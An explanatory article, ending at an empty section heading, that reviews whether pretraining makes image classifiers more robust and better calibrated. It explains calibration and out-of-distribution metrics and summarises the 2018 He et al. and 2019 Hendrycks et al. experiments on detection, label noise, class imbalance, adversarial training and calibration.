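# Does pretraining make deep classifiers more robust and better at judging their own uncertainty?

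## What is being compared, and how are robustness and uncertainty measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one class from a fixed list. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of layers that transform numbers using adjustable weights. Training changes those weights so that the network's answers on labelled examples come closer to the labels. Training from scratch starts with random weights. In pretraining, engineers first train the network on another dataset, usually a much larger one, and then use the resulting weights as the starting point for the task of interest.

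Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether pretraining produces a better classifier or only shortens training. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) argued in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* that it mainly saves time. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that the benefit lies in robustness and uncertainty rather than plain accuracy. Robustness here means how well a classifier copes with wrong labels or altered inputs, and uncertainty means how well its probabilities reflect its chance of being wrong. Each has its own measures, most of which have quirks that can favour either pretraining or training from scratch.

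### Random and pretrained starts

For images, pretraining usually means training a network on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. The network's last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per class. To adapt the network to a new task with ten classes, an engineer replaces that layer with one that has ten outputs and keeps the rest. The engineer then fine-tunes the network, meaning that training continues on the ten-class data.

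In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pretrained networks on 1.28 million, 14.2 million or about 300 million labelled images. For tasks with fewer than 20,000 labelled examples, they then fine-tuned the networks for 500 steps of 512 images each. Counting repeats, each network processed at least 115 million images during pretraining and 256,000 during fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network, so it can alter what the network learned in pretraining. Linear probing avoids this by training only the new last layer and freezing the rest. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) note in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that full fine-tuning typically gives higher accuracy than linear probing on in-distribution data, which comes from the same source as the task's training set.

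Pretraining itself comes in several kinds:

- With labelled images, the network practises ordinary classification on a large set of classes.
- Self-supervision needs no labels: a method such as SimCLR trains the network to give two altered copies of one picture similar internal descriptions, and different pictures different ones.
- With image-text pairs, a network such as CLIP learns to match pictures to their captions, and can afterwards classify without any fine-tuning by comparing a picture with the names of the classes.
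- Masked-text pretraining, the method behind the language network BERT, hides some of the words in a passage and trains the network to fill them in.

Two "pretrained" classifiers can differ in the amount and type of data they were trained on and in their training objective, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.

### From raw scores to confidence

For each input the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be any number, negative ones included. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

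$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose an image gets the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is cat, and its confidence, the probability of the top answer, is 0.67.

Nothing in the formula guarantees that an answer with confidence 0.67 is right 67% of the time. Calibration is the degree to which that holds. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it, out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ for the answer, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

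$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A finite test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the result:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

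Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in group $m$, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Take ten predictions, six with confidence 0.9 and four with confidence 0.6:

| Group | Predictions | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Low | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.20. The classifier is overconfident in the high-confidence group and underconfident in the low-confidence group, and the formula counts both as error. The root-mean-square calibration error, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count more. Here it is 0.204.

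The ECE can change considerably with the grouping, even when the classifier and test set are essentially the same. Merging all ten predictions into one group gives an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.08 because the two errors partly cancel. If the confidences are instead moved slightly apart so that each prediction has its own group, each gap becomes the distance between a confidence and either 0 or 1, and the ECE rises to 0.40.

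*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) reports that grouping always biases the estimate downwards, while having few predictions per group always biases it upwards. The upward bias tends to be smaller for more accurate classifiers, because a group's measured accuracy is noisiest when the true value is near 50% and steadier when it is near 100%. ECE figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same grouping rule and test sets of similar size, and even then with some care.

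The Brier score avoids groups altogether. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[y_i = k] - p_{i,k}\bigr)^2$$

For the cat-dog-horse image above, the score is about 0.06 if the animal is a cat and 0.34 if it is a dog, where lower is better. The drawback of not using groups is that the score mixes calibration with accuracy.

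### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration is general overconfidence or underconfidence, which temperature scaling corrects by dividing every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the confidence in cat falls from 0.67 to 0.51. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest average log probability on labelled examples that the network has not trained on.

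Dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the scores that has this property. They also point out that if the classifier gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting $T$ shrinks towards zero and the corrected classifier becomes completely certain of everything. This is a real risk when the held-out set is small.

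A single $T$ cannot correct both groups in the table above. A higher $T$ would lower both confidences, closing the gap in the high group but widening it in the low one. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same source. If they don't, the $T$ fitted on the held-out data may be wrong for the test data.

Temperature scaling takes seconds and needs only some spare labelled data, which affects what should count as a gain from pretraining. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that researchers should compare the log-probabilities of different models only after giving each its best temperature, because the ranking can otherwise be almost arbitrary. Similarly, if a pretrained network has a lower ECE than one trained from scratch before scaling, but the two tie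 afterwards, then temperature scaling could have provided the same improvement without pretraining.

### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs that belong to none of the classifier's known classes. Softmax probabilities always sum to one over those classes, so a classifier with the classes cat, dog and horse will divide all the probability among those three even when the input is a bicycle.

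The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating an input as more suspicious the lower its maximum softmax probability. They warned that this probability can't be trusted on its own, because the exponential in the softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in probability, and a meaningless input can easily get high confidence. But the detector only requires that unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower confidence than familiar ones.

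AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that tendency as the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images get confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.70 and 0.50. The unfamiliar image has the lower confidence, and so the higher anomaly score, in five of the six possible pairs. The exception is 0.70 against 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

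The detection score depends only on how the images rank by confidence. A classifier that gave 0.99 confidence to every familiar image and 0.98 to every unfamiliar one would score 100% while being far too confident about the unfamiliar ones. Good detection is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration, and vice versa.

### Wrong labels, damaged images and shifted data

Robustness covers several problems. One is label noise, which means that some training labels are wrong while the test labels stay correct. Hendrycks and colleagues add this noise artificially. At noise strength $s$, each training label has probability $s$ of being replaced by one picked at random from all $K$ classes. Under their formula the random pick can be the correct class, so with ten classes a strength of 0.6 makes about 54% of the labels wrong. They train a separate network at each of eleven strengths from 0 to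 1, plot test error against strength, join the points with straight lines and report the area under the curve, which is the average error over all noise levels. For example, errors of 10%, 30% and 90% at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 would give an area of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%. The curve tracks the risk of memorisation, in which the network fits individual wrong labels instead of the pattern that the correct ones share.

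An image corruption is damage such as blur, noise or compression that leaves the correct label unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet's validation images. For each corruption type, their main score adds up a classifier's errors over the severities and divides by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard and easy corruptions count equally. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the increase in error caused by the corruption. They distinguish average-case robustness, which corruption tests measure, from worst-case robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes that an attacker computes to make one particular classifier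 fail.

Corruption is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on for its task and the data it is tested on. Accuracy nearly always falls under a shift, so we need a way to compare the drops. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that goes from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

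Their solution is to ask what shifted accuracy one should expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Across many models without special robustness training the two accuracies lie close to a line, once a suitable transformation has stretched the axes. Write $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then its distance above the line:

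$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr)$$

Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy on shifted data for models with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 79% for models with 90%. The model that scores 75% on shifted data then has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the one that scores 76% has −3. To study pretraining, Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw the line through models trained from scratch, so a positive value means more accuracy on shifted data than a scratch-trained model of equal ordinary accuracy would have. The method depends on the line fitting well, and they study only shifts where it does. A pretrained model with zero effective robustness can still be a better choice to deploy than a scratch-trained one, because it can be more accurate on both tests while staying on the line.

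### Why accuracy belongs beside every figure

Effective robustness adjusts for accuracy, but most of the other measures do not. This matters because pretrained networks are often more accurate, especially when the task has little data.

A classifier's ECE can fall without the classifier getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99, its ECE is 0.19 at 80% accuracy but only 0.04 at 95% accuracy. Even a useless classifier can have a perfect ECE, because, as Ashukha and colleagues observe, constant, uniform predictions minimise it. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, so its ECE is zero.

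Researchers also use AUROC to test how well low confidence identifies a classifier's own mistakes, but these scores can't be compared between models. Ashukha and colleagues point out that each model makes different mistakes and so faces a different detection problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a method can score higher on this AUROC just because it is more accurate, and adds a score that subtracts what an ideal ranking would achieve with the same number of errors.

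OOD detection compares models more fairly, since every model is tested on the same familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But a network that separates the known classes more cleanly will probably give familiar images higher confidence, and that alone can raise its AUROC. The noise curve and the unadjusted corruption score both include the error on clean data, so a model with lower clean error gets a better score even if noise or blur adds just as much error.

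Users still benefit from the improvement, but pretraining may have a separate effect on uncertainty or robustness, or it may only raise accuracy, which then improves the other measures. To tell these apart, a study can compare models of equal accuracy or, as Minderer and colleagues do for the Brier score, remove the part of the score that accuracy predicts and examine the rest. At minimum, it should report the accuracies.

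### A longer baseline and a larger shift

One of the two most useful tests for telling lasting gains from apparent ones is to train the network from scratch for long enough. He and colleagues argue that equal schedules are unfair to this network because typical ImageNet pretraining passes over more than a million images a hundred times. The pretrained network can therefore already detect edges and textures when it starts the new task, while a randomly initialised network still has to learn them. The training settings matter too. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that training from random weights generally worked best with larger steps and stronger weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) than fine-tuning did, and that it always benefited from longer training, whereas fine-tuning did not. A baseline trained with the fine-tuned network's settings is therefore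 likely to be weak.

Training the baseline from scratch for longer can match the amount of training a pretrained model receives, but not the variety of its data, because a thousand passes over 50,000 images still show the network only 50,000 different images. If the pretrained model still does better than a long baseline run, the gain may therefore come from the variety of the pretraining set. When some training labels are wrong, longer training also gives the network more time to memorise them, so the fair comparison is with a baseline run stopped when it performs best on held-out data, however early that is.

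The other test moves the test data further from the training data. Shifts range from light blur, through new photographs of the same classes, to drawings in place of photographs. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses changes that a deployed system would meet, such as a new scanner or a different way of staining tissue samples. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic when it comes from altering existing images and natural when the images are unmodified. They caution that robustness to synthetic shifts is at best a weak guide to robustness to natural ones. Shifts differ in type as well as distance. An out-of-support shift introduces inputs that could not have come from the training source, such as night scenes after training on daytime photographs, while an in-support shift only changes how often familiar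 inputs appear.

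## What did the 2018 and 2019 experiments find?

The two founding studies tested networks on different tasks. Kaiming He and colleagues studied object detection, in which a network must find every object in a photograph, draw a box around it and name it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to classify very small images.

### Object detection from random weights

The 2018 study used COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training photographs, each containing an average of seven labelled objects from 80 categories. At the time, most detectors started from ImageNet weights. Researchers widely believed that training one from scratch was difficult, and some had designed special networks for the purpose. Kaiming He and colleagues instead took a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, and changed its normalisation and the length of its training.

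Normalisation layers rescale the numbers inside a network to keep training stable. The usual kind, batch normalisation, computes their average and spread over the images a processor is handling at that moment. Detection needs large images, so each processor held only two, and statistics from two images are very noisy. Engineers can avoid this problem in a pretrained detector by freezing the statistics from pretraining, but a randomly initialised network has none to freeze. He and colleagues therefore used either group normalisation, which doesn't depend on how many images the processor holds, or a synchronised version of batch normalisation, which pools statistics across several processors. They gave the pretrained detectors the same new layers. Some of the earlier trouble with training from scratch thus came from normalisation and had little to do with what ImageNet teaches a network.

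The second change was to train for longer. Engineers normally fine-tuned this detector for 90,000 or 180,000 steps of 16 images, but He and colleagues trained it for up to 540,000 steps, about 72 passes over COCO. They lengthened only the first phase, which makes large updates to the model's weights, because long training with small updates often led to overfitting (fitting the training images closely in ways that don't carry over to new ones).

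Even with its schedule tripled, the network trained from scratch processed only about 8.5 million images, counting repeats, while the pretrained network processed 128 million in pretraining and 2.8 million in fine-tuning. But COCO images are much larger than ImageNet ones, so the two networks processed similar numbers of pixels. At the image sizes that He and colleagues give, the totals are roughly 9.1 trillion pixels from scratch and 9.4 trillion with pretraining.

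They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding and correctly naming many objects with few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, and the main score averages over several overlap requirements. These are the results for two sizes of network, ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101:

| Training steps on COCO | 180,000 | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
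|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101, from scratch | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

At 180,000 training steps, the pretrained ResNet-50 scored about 3.5 points higher than the one trained from scratch. By 540,000 steps this advantage had disappeared, because the extra training improved the pretrained network by only 0.8 points and the other by 4.5.

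The final differences in the table are too small to favour either start. Training from scratch did somewhat better when the score required a close overlap between the boxes, with 45.6 against 44.6 for pretraining on ResNet-50 and 47.0 against 46.2 on ResNet-101. He et al. suggest that ImageNet classification helps a network recognise objects but does little to help it locate them exactly. Their results on human keypoints, a task that requires locating points on a person's body, fit that explanation, as the scratch-trained network matched the pretrained one (65.6 against 65.5) after only 180,000 steps. The main result also held for a much larger network (50.9 from scratch, 50.3 pretrained) and roughly for VGG-16, an older design without normalisation layers (35.2 against 35.6).

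### Where catching up fails

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller parts of COCO to test whether pretraining matters more when the task has less data. With 35,000 images and the standard settings, even the pretrained detector overfitted. They searched for settings that suited the pretrained detector, then used the same settings to train one from scratch, which favours pretraining.

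| COCO training images | Pretrained AP | From-scratch AP |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images, less than a tenth of the dataset, the detector trained from scratch still caught up, although it needed 220,000 steps and the pretrained one needed 60,000. Somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images, it stopped catching up. At 1,000 images, tuning the settings separately for training from scratch raised its score only to 5.4. It fitted its training images as well as the pretrained detector did, so the problem was overfitting, and more steps would not have helped.

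Other properties of a dataset matter besides its number of images. PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, supplied about 15,000 training images. The scratch-trained detector scored 77.6 and the pretrained one 82.7, even though the scratch-trained detector trained for eight times as many steps. VOC images contain an average of 2.3 objects from 20 categories, and He and colleagues suspect that having fewer objects and categories hurts in the same way as having fewer images.

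They concluded that ImageNet pretraining speeds up learning but does not necessarily improve final accuracy unless the task's dataset is very small. It also doesn't automatically reduce overfitting, and they suggested that money for labelling may be better spent on data for the target task than on a general pretraining set. They still called ImageNet helpful, since pretrained weights are freely available and shorten experiments. They measured only forms of detection accuracy, on undamaged images from the same source as the training data. They didn't measure calibration or any other form of uncertainty, and they didn't test wrong labels or altered images.

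Even for accuracy, the conclusion depended on the kind of pretraining. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2021), whose team included all three 2018 authors, compared several ways to initialize a newer type of network, including training from scratch for up to 400 passes over COCO. With the larger network, training from scratch reached 50.7 AP, again beating pretraining on ImageNet labels, which reached 49.3. But pretraining the network to fill in hidden parts of each image reached 53.3. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art detection with a small detector trained on top of frozen pretrained weights.

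### The networks and recipes of the 2019 reply

Hendrycks and colleagues used two standard datasets of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, so CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. For the uncertainty tests they added Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 ImageNet classes.

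The pretraining data came from *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, for which Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank every ImageNet picture to 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels and kept all 1,000 classes. The shrunken pictures still hold much of the original information. Their best network for the 32 by 32 pictures ranked the correct class first for 59% of images, about as often as AlexNet did with full-sized ones.

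All the main experiments used Wide Residual Networks. Most used a 40-2 network, which has 40 layers and twice the basic width. The adversarial tests used a 28-10 network, which has 28 layers and ten times the basic width.

Networks trained from scratch normally made 100 passes over the task's training set with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.1. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off 30% of the units in a layer at each step to discourage overfitting. Pretrained networks were usually fully fine-tuned without dropout at a learning rate of 0.001, for 10 passes on CIFAR and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. However, fine-tuning lasted 50 passes in the class imbalance experiments and 5 in adversarial training, and it used a learning rate of 0.01 when combined with noise-correction methods. The pretrained and from-scratch networks therefore differed in training settings as well as starting weights,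 which affects how fair the comparison was.

These are the main outcomes, all in percent. The class-imbalance rows show the most severe imbalance of the seven that they tried.

| Measure | Dataset | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over all label-noise strengths (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 28.7 | 15.9 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| Error with unequal class sizes (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 8.0 |
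| | CIFAR-100 | 69.7 | 37.8 |
| Accuracy under adversarial attack (higher is better) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | 57.4 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| OOD detection AUROC (higher is better) | CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 94.5 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 83.1 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 71.8 | 73.9 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 8.5 | 4.2 |

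### Wrong labels

Pretraining cut the label-noise error by 45% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure slightly understates the effect because it includes noise strength 1, where every training label is random and neither network can do better than guessing. That endpoint adds about 4.5 points to both networks' CIFAR-10 error. Without it, pretraining cuts the error by slightly more than half.

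He and colleagues' remedy of longer training does not help when many labels are wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network from scratch on heavily mislabelled data and found that its test performance eventually got worse as it began to memorise the wrong labels.

They also combined pretraining with two methods designed for wrong labels. Both estimate a table of probabilities $C_{ij}$, the chance that an example whose true class is $i$ carries the label $j$. Training multiplies the network's class probabilities by this table to get the probability of each label, then compares the result with the labels in the training set. For example, if 20% of the cats in the training set are labelled "dog", an image that the network classifies as a cat with probability 1 should have the label "dog" with probability 0.2. A cat labelled "dog" then pulls the network much less towards the wrong answer.

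The methods differ in how they estimate the table. Forward correction uses only the noisy data. It picks images that a first network classifies with high confidence and assumes those classifications are correct. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced Gold Loss Correction (GLC), which uses a small set of examples with trusted labels. To fill in the row for cats, for instance, GLC runs a network trained on the noisy labels on the images with a trusted "cat" label and averages the resulting probabilities. A second network then trains on all the examples, with the correction applied only to those without trusted labels.

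| Dataset and start | No correction | Forward correction | GLC, 5% trusted labels | GLC, 10% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Pretraining and GLC complement each other. A pretrained network with 5% trusted labels beat one trained from scratch with 10%, so pretraining helped more than doubling the trusted data. Forward correction improved networks trained from scratch by about three points, but it added almost nothing to pretraining on CIFAR-10 and made the result 3.7 points worse on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing new noise-correction methods on pretrained networks, because gains on a weak baseline may not carry over to a strong one.

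ImageNet contains many correctly labelled pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, which could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers removed 153 related classes, many of them dog breeds, and pretrained again. The CIFAR-10 noise error was 14.5, slightly better than the 15.9 with all the classes, so the gain doesn't depend on correctly labelled examples of the same objects. Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, gave errors of 19.3 on CIFAR-10 and 49.5 on CIFAR-100. Both beat training from scratch, but on CIFAR-100 the gain was only about a third as large as with ImageNet.

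The benefit of pretraining also depended on the network. With an All Convolutional Network, a simpler design, pretraining reduced the error from 23.7 to 14.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 46.5 to 41.0 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain was 5.5 points, compared with 16.3 for the Wide Residual Network. Most of this difference arose because the simpler network did much better when trained from scratch (46.5 against 55.4), though it also did slightly worse after pretraining. The finding that pretraining helps is therefore well supported, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how badly the network handles noise when trained from scratch.

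### Unequal class sizes

For the class-imbalance test, Hendrycks and colleagues cut down the training sets so that class sizes ranged from 5,000 to 250 images in CIFAR-10 and from 500 to 25 in CIFAR-100, but kept the test sets balanced. Networks trained on such data tend to neglect the rare classes. Engineers can counter this by repeating the rare examples, giving them more weight, or creating artificial ones. Under the most severe imbalance, the best of these remedies was SMOTE, which creates new examples by blending similar ones from the same class. Its error rates were 19.7% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on CIFAR-100. Pretrained networks without any of these remedies had error rates of 8.0% and 37.8%.

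Much of the gain came from the rare classes. On CIFAR-10, pretraining reduced the error on classes with fewer examples than average from 26.0% to 8.8%. Pretraining helped less under the mildest imbalance, but it still reduced the overall error from 15.8% to 7.2%.

These results are mostly consistent with the 2018 study. Cutting classes down leaves fewer training images in total and very few for some classes, and He and colleagues had found that pretraining raises accuracy when data are scarce. The overlap with ImageNet also matters more here than it did for label noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the related classes from pretraining, the CIFAR-10 error rose by 2.1 points from around 8%, which means about a quarter more mistakes. They present this increase as small, and it is small compared with the gain over SMOTE.

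### Adversarial perturbations

In the adversarial test, an attacker can change each colour value in an image by at most 8 levels out of 255, which is hard for a person to notice. The attacker knows the network's weights and adjusts the image in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. A network with ordinary training fell from 96.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.0% under attack.

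The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network at every training step and trains it on the altered images. A network trained this way from scratch on CIFAR-10 classified every attacked training image correctly, but only 45.8% of attacked test images. This gap suggested that the defence needs more data than CIFAR-10 contains, and Hendrycks and colleagues looked for that data in ImageNet.

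Ordinary pretraining did not provide substantial robustness. The researchers had to use adversarial training during pretraining too, with attacks designed to cause any wrong answer. Attacks designed to cause one particular wrong answer did not work well enough. After five more epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy under attack reached 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100. This gain came from a specialized, compute-intensive form of pretraining, so ordinary ImageNet weights are unlikely to provide it.

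Pretraining hardly changed accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% from scratch and 87.1% with pretraining, and on CIFAR-100 it was 59.1% and 59.2%. These results are the study's best evidence for its claim that pretraining can improve robustness without changing accuracy. They are the only clean accuracies in its tables that compare networks with and without pretraining after training on the full, correctly labelled CIFAR datasets.

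Two further experiments suggest that the robustness came from the pretrained layers themselves. Adversarially training only a linear layer on top of the frozen pretrained network gave 46.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than adversarially training a whole network from scratch. In a smaller network, removing the classes related to CIFAR-10 from pretraining lowered accuracy under attack by only about one point.

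The original test attacked each image in 20 steps. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, used 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts on a sample of 1,000 images, which reduced the pretrained network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 52.9%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) used a suite of attacks and measured 54.9%, compared with 44.0% for a well-known network adversarially trained from scratch. Newer defences have since passed the 2019 result for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

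### Unfamiliar inputs

For OOD detection, Hendrycks and colleagues used low confidence as the anomaly score. They tested each network against eight sets of unfamiliar images and averaged the AUROC over the sets and over five training runs. The averages rose on all three datasets, but they hide very different results for different kinds of image:

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, scratch → pretrained | CIFAR-100, scratch → pretrained | Tiny ImageNet, scratch → pretrained |
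|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.2 → 96.7 | 48.8 → 96.5 | 49.4 → 67.4 |
| Rademacher noise | 97.5 → 97.6 | 52.3 → 98.8 | 70.7 → 75.0 |
| Artificial blobs | 94.7 → 97.2 | 85.9 → 89.6 | 76.2 → 69.5 |
| Textures | 88.3 → 93.7 | 73.5 → 79.7 | 68.7 → 72.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.8 → 95.7 | 74.5 → 79.6 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.4 → 91.0 | 74.1 → 74.6 | 76.8 → 74.6 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 88.7 → 93.7 | 70.5 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 71.6 |
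| Other object photographs | 87.1 → 90.7 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 71.7 |

The last row shows results for the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100 images, the CIFAR-100 networks on CIFAR-10 images, and the Tiny ImageNet networks on images from other ImageNet classes.

On CIFAR-10, pretraining helped against every set. On CIFAR-100, the average rose from 69.4 to 83.1, but most of that gain comes from the two sets of random noise. Without them, the gain is 2.6 points, from 75.7 to 78.3. The network trained from scratch was about as confident on noise as on real photographs, and pretraining fixed that almost completely. Pretraining made practically no difference against scenes and other object photographs.

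Tiny ImageNet had the smallest average gain, 2.1 points, and pretraining made detection worse on four of the eight sets. Without the two noise sets, the average falls from 75.7 to 74.8. Tiny ImageNet was also the only one of the three datasets for which Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the overlapping classes, all 200, from the pretraining data used for the main results. Pretraining may therefore help detection mainly when the pretraining data includes the familiar classes. The results don't establish this, because Tiny ImageNet also differs from CIFAR in image size and number of classes, and the researchers did not repeat the CIFAR detection test with related classes removed.

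### Calibration

The calibration results are more uniform. Pretraining at least halved the root-mean-square error on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-100 the error fell from 13.3 to 3.6. An unsquared version of the measure, which has the same form as the ECE, fell from 2.9 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10, from 10.3 to 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and from 7.0 to 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet. Calibration improved on Tiny ImageNet even though pretraining had excluded its classes and detection barely improved. On CIFAR-10, pretraining on Places365 worked nearly as well as pretraining on ImageNet, with a root-mean-square error of 3.1 against 2.9.

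Hendrycks and colleagues used these results to answer the 2018 claim about overfitting. They argued that the claim holds for accuracy, but that an overfitted network can also be overconfident, which comparing accuracy alone would not show.

The smallest calibration errors may be inflated because the measure sorted predictions into groups of only 100. At that size, even a perfectly calibrated group with 95% accuracy would show an average gap of about 1.7 points. The pretrained CIFAR-10 network may therefore be better calibrated than its score suggests. A more serious problem is that the study doesn't report accuracies alongside the calibration errors, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from fewer mistakes.

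On Tiny ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the pretrained network's root-mean-square error from 4.15 to 3.55, so combining the two methods worked better than pretraining alone. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't report the scratch-trained network's error after temperature scaling, so it's also unclear whether pretraining does more than this simple correction. They object that temperature scaling takes extra computation and labelled data, whereas pretraining requires no extra data collection. This ignores the work of collecting and labelling ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, an omission that He and colleagues had criticised a year earlier.

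## Can longer training from scratch close the gap?

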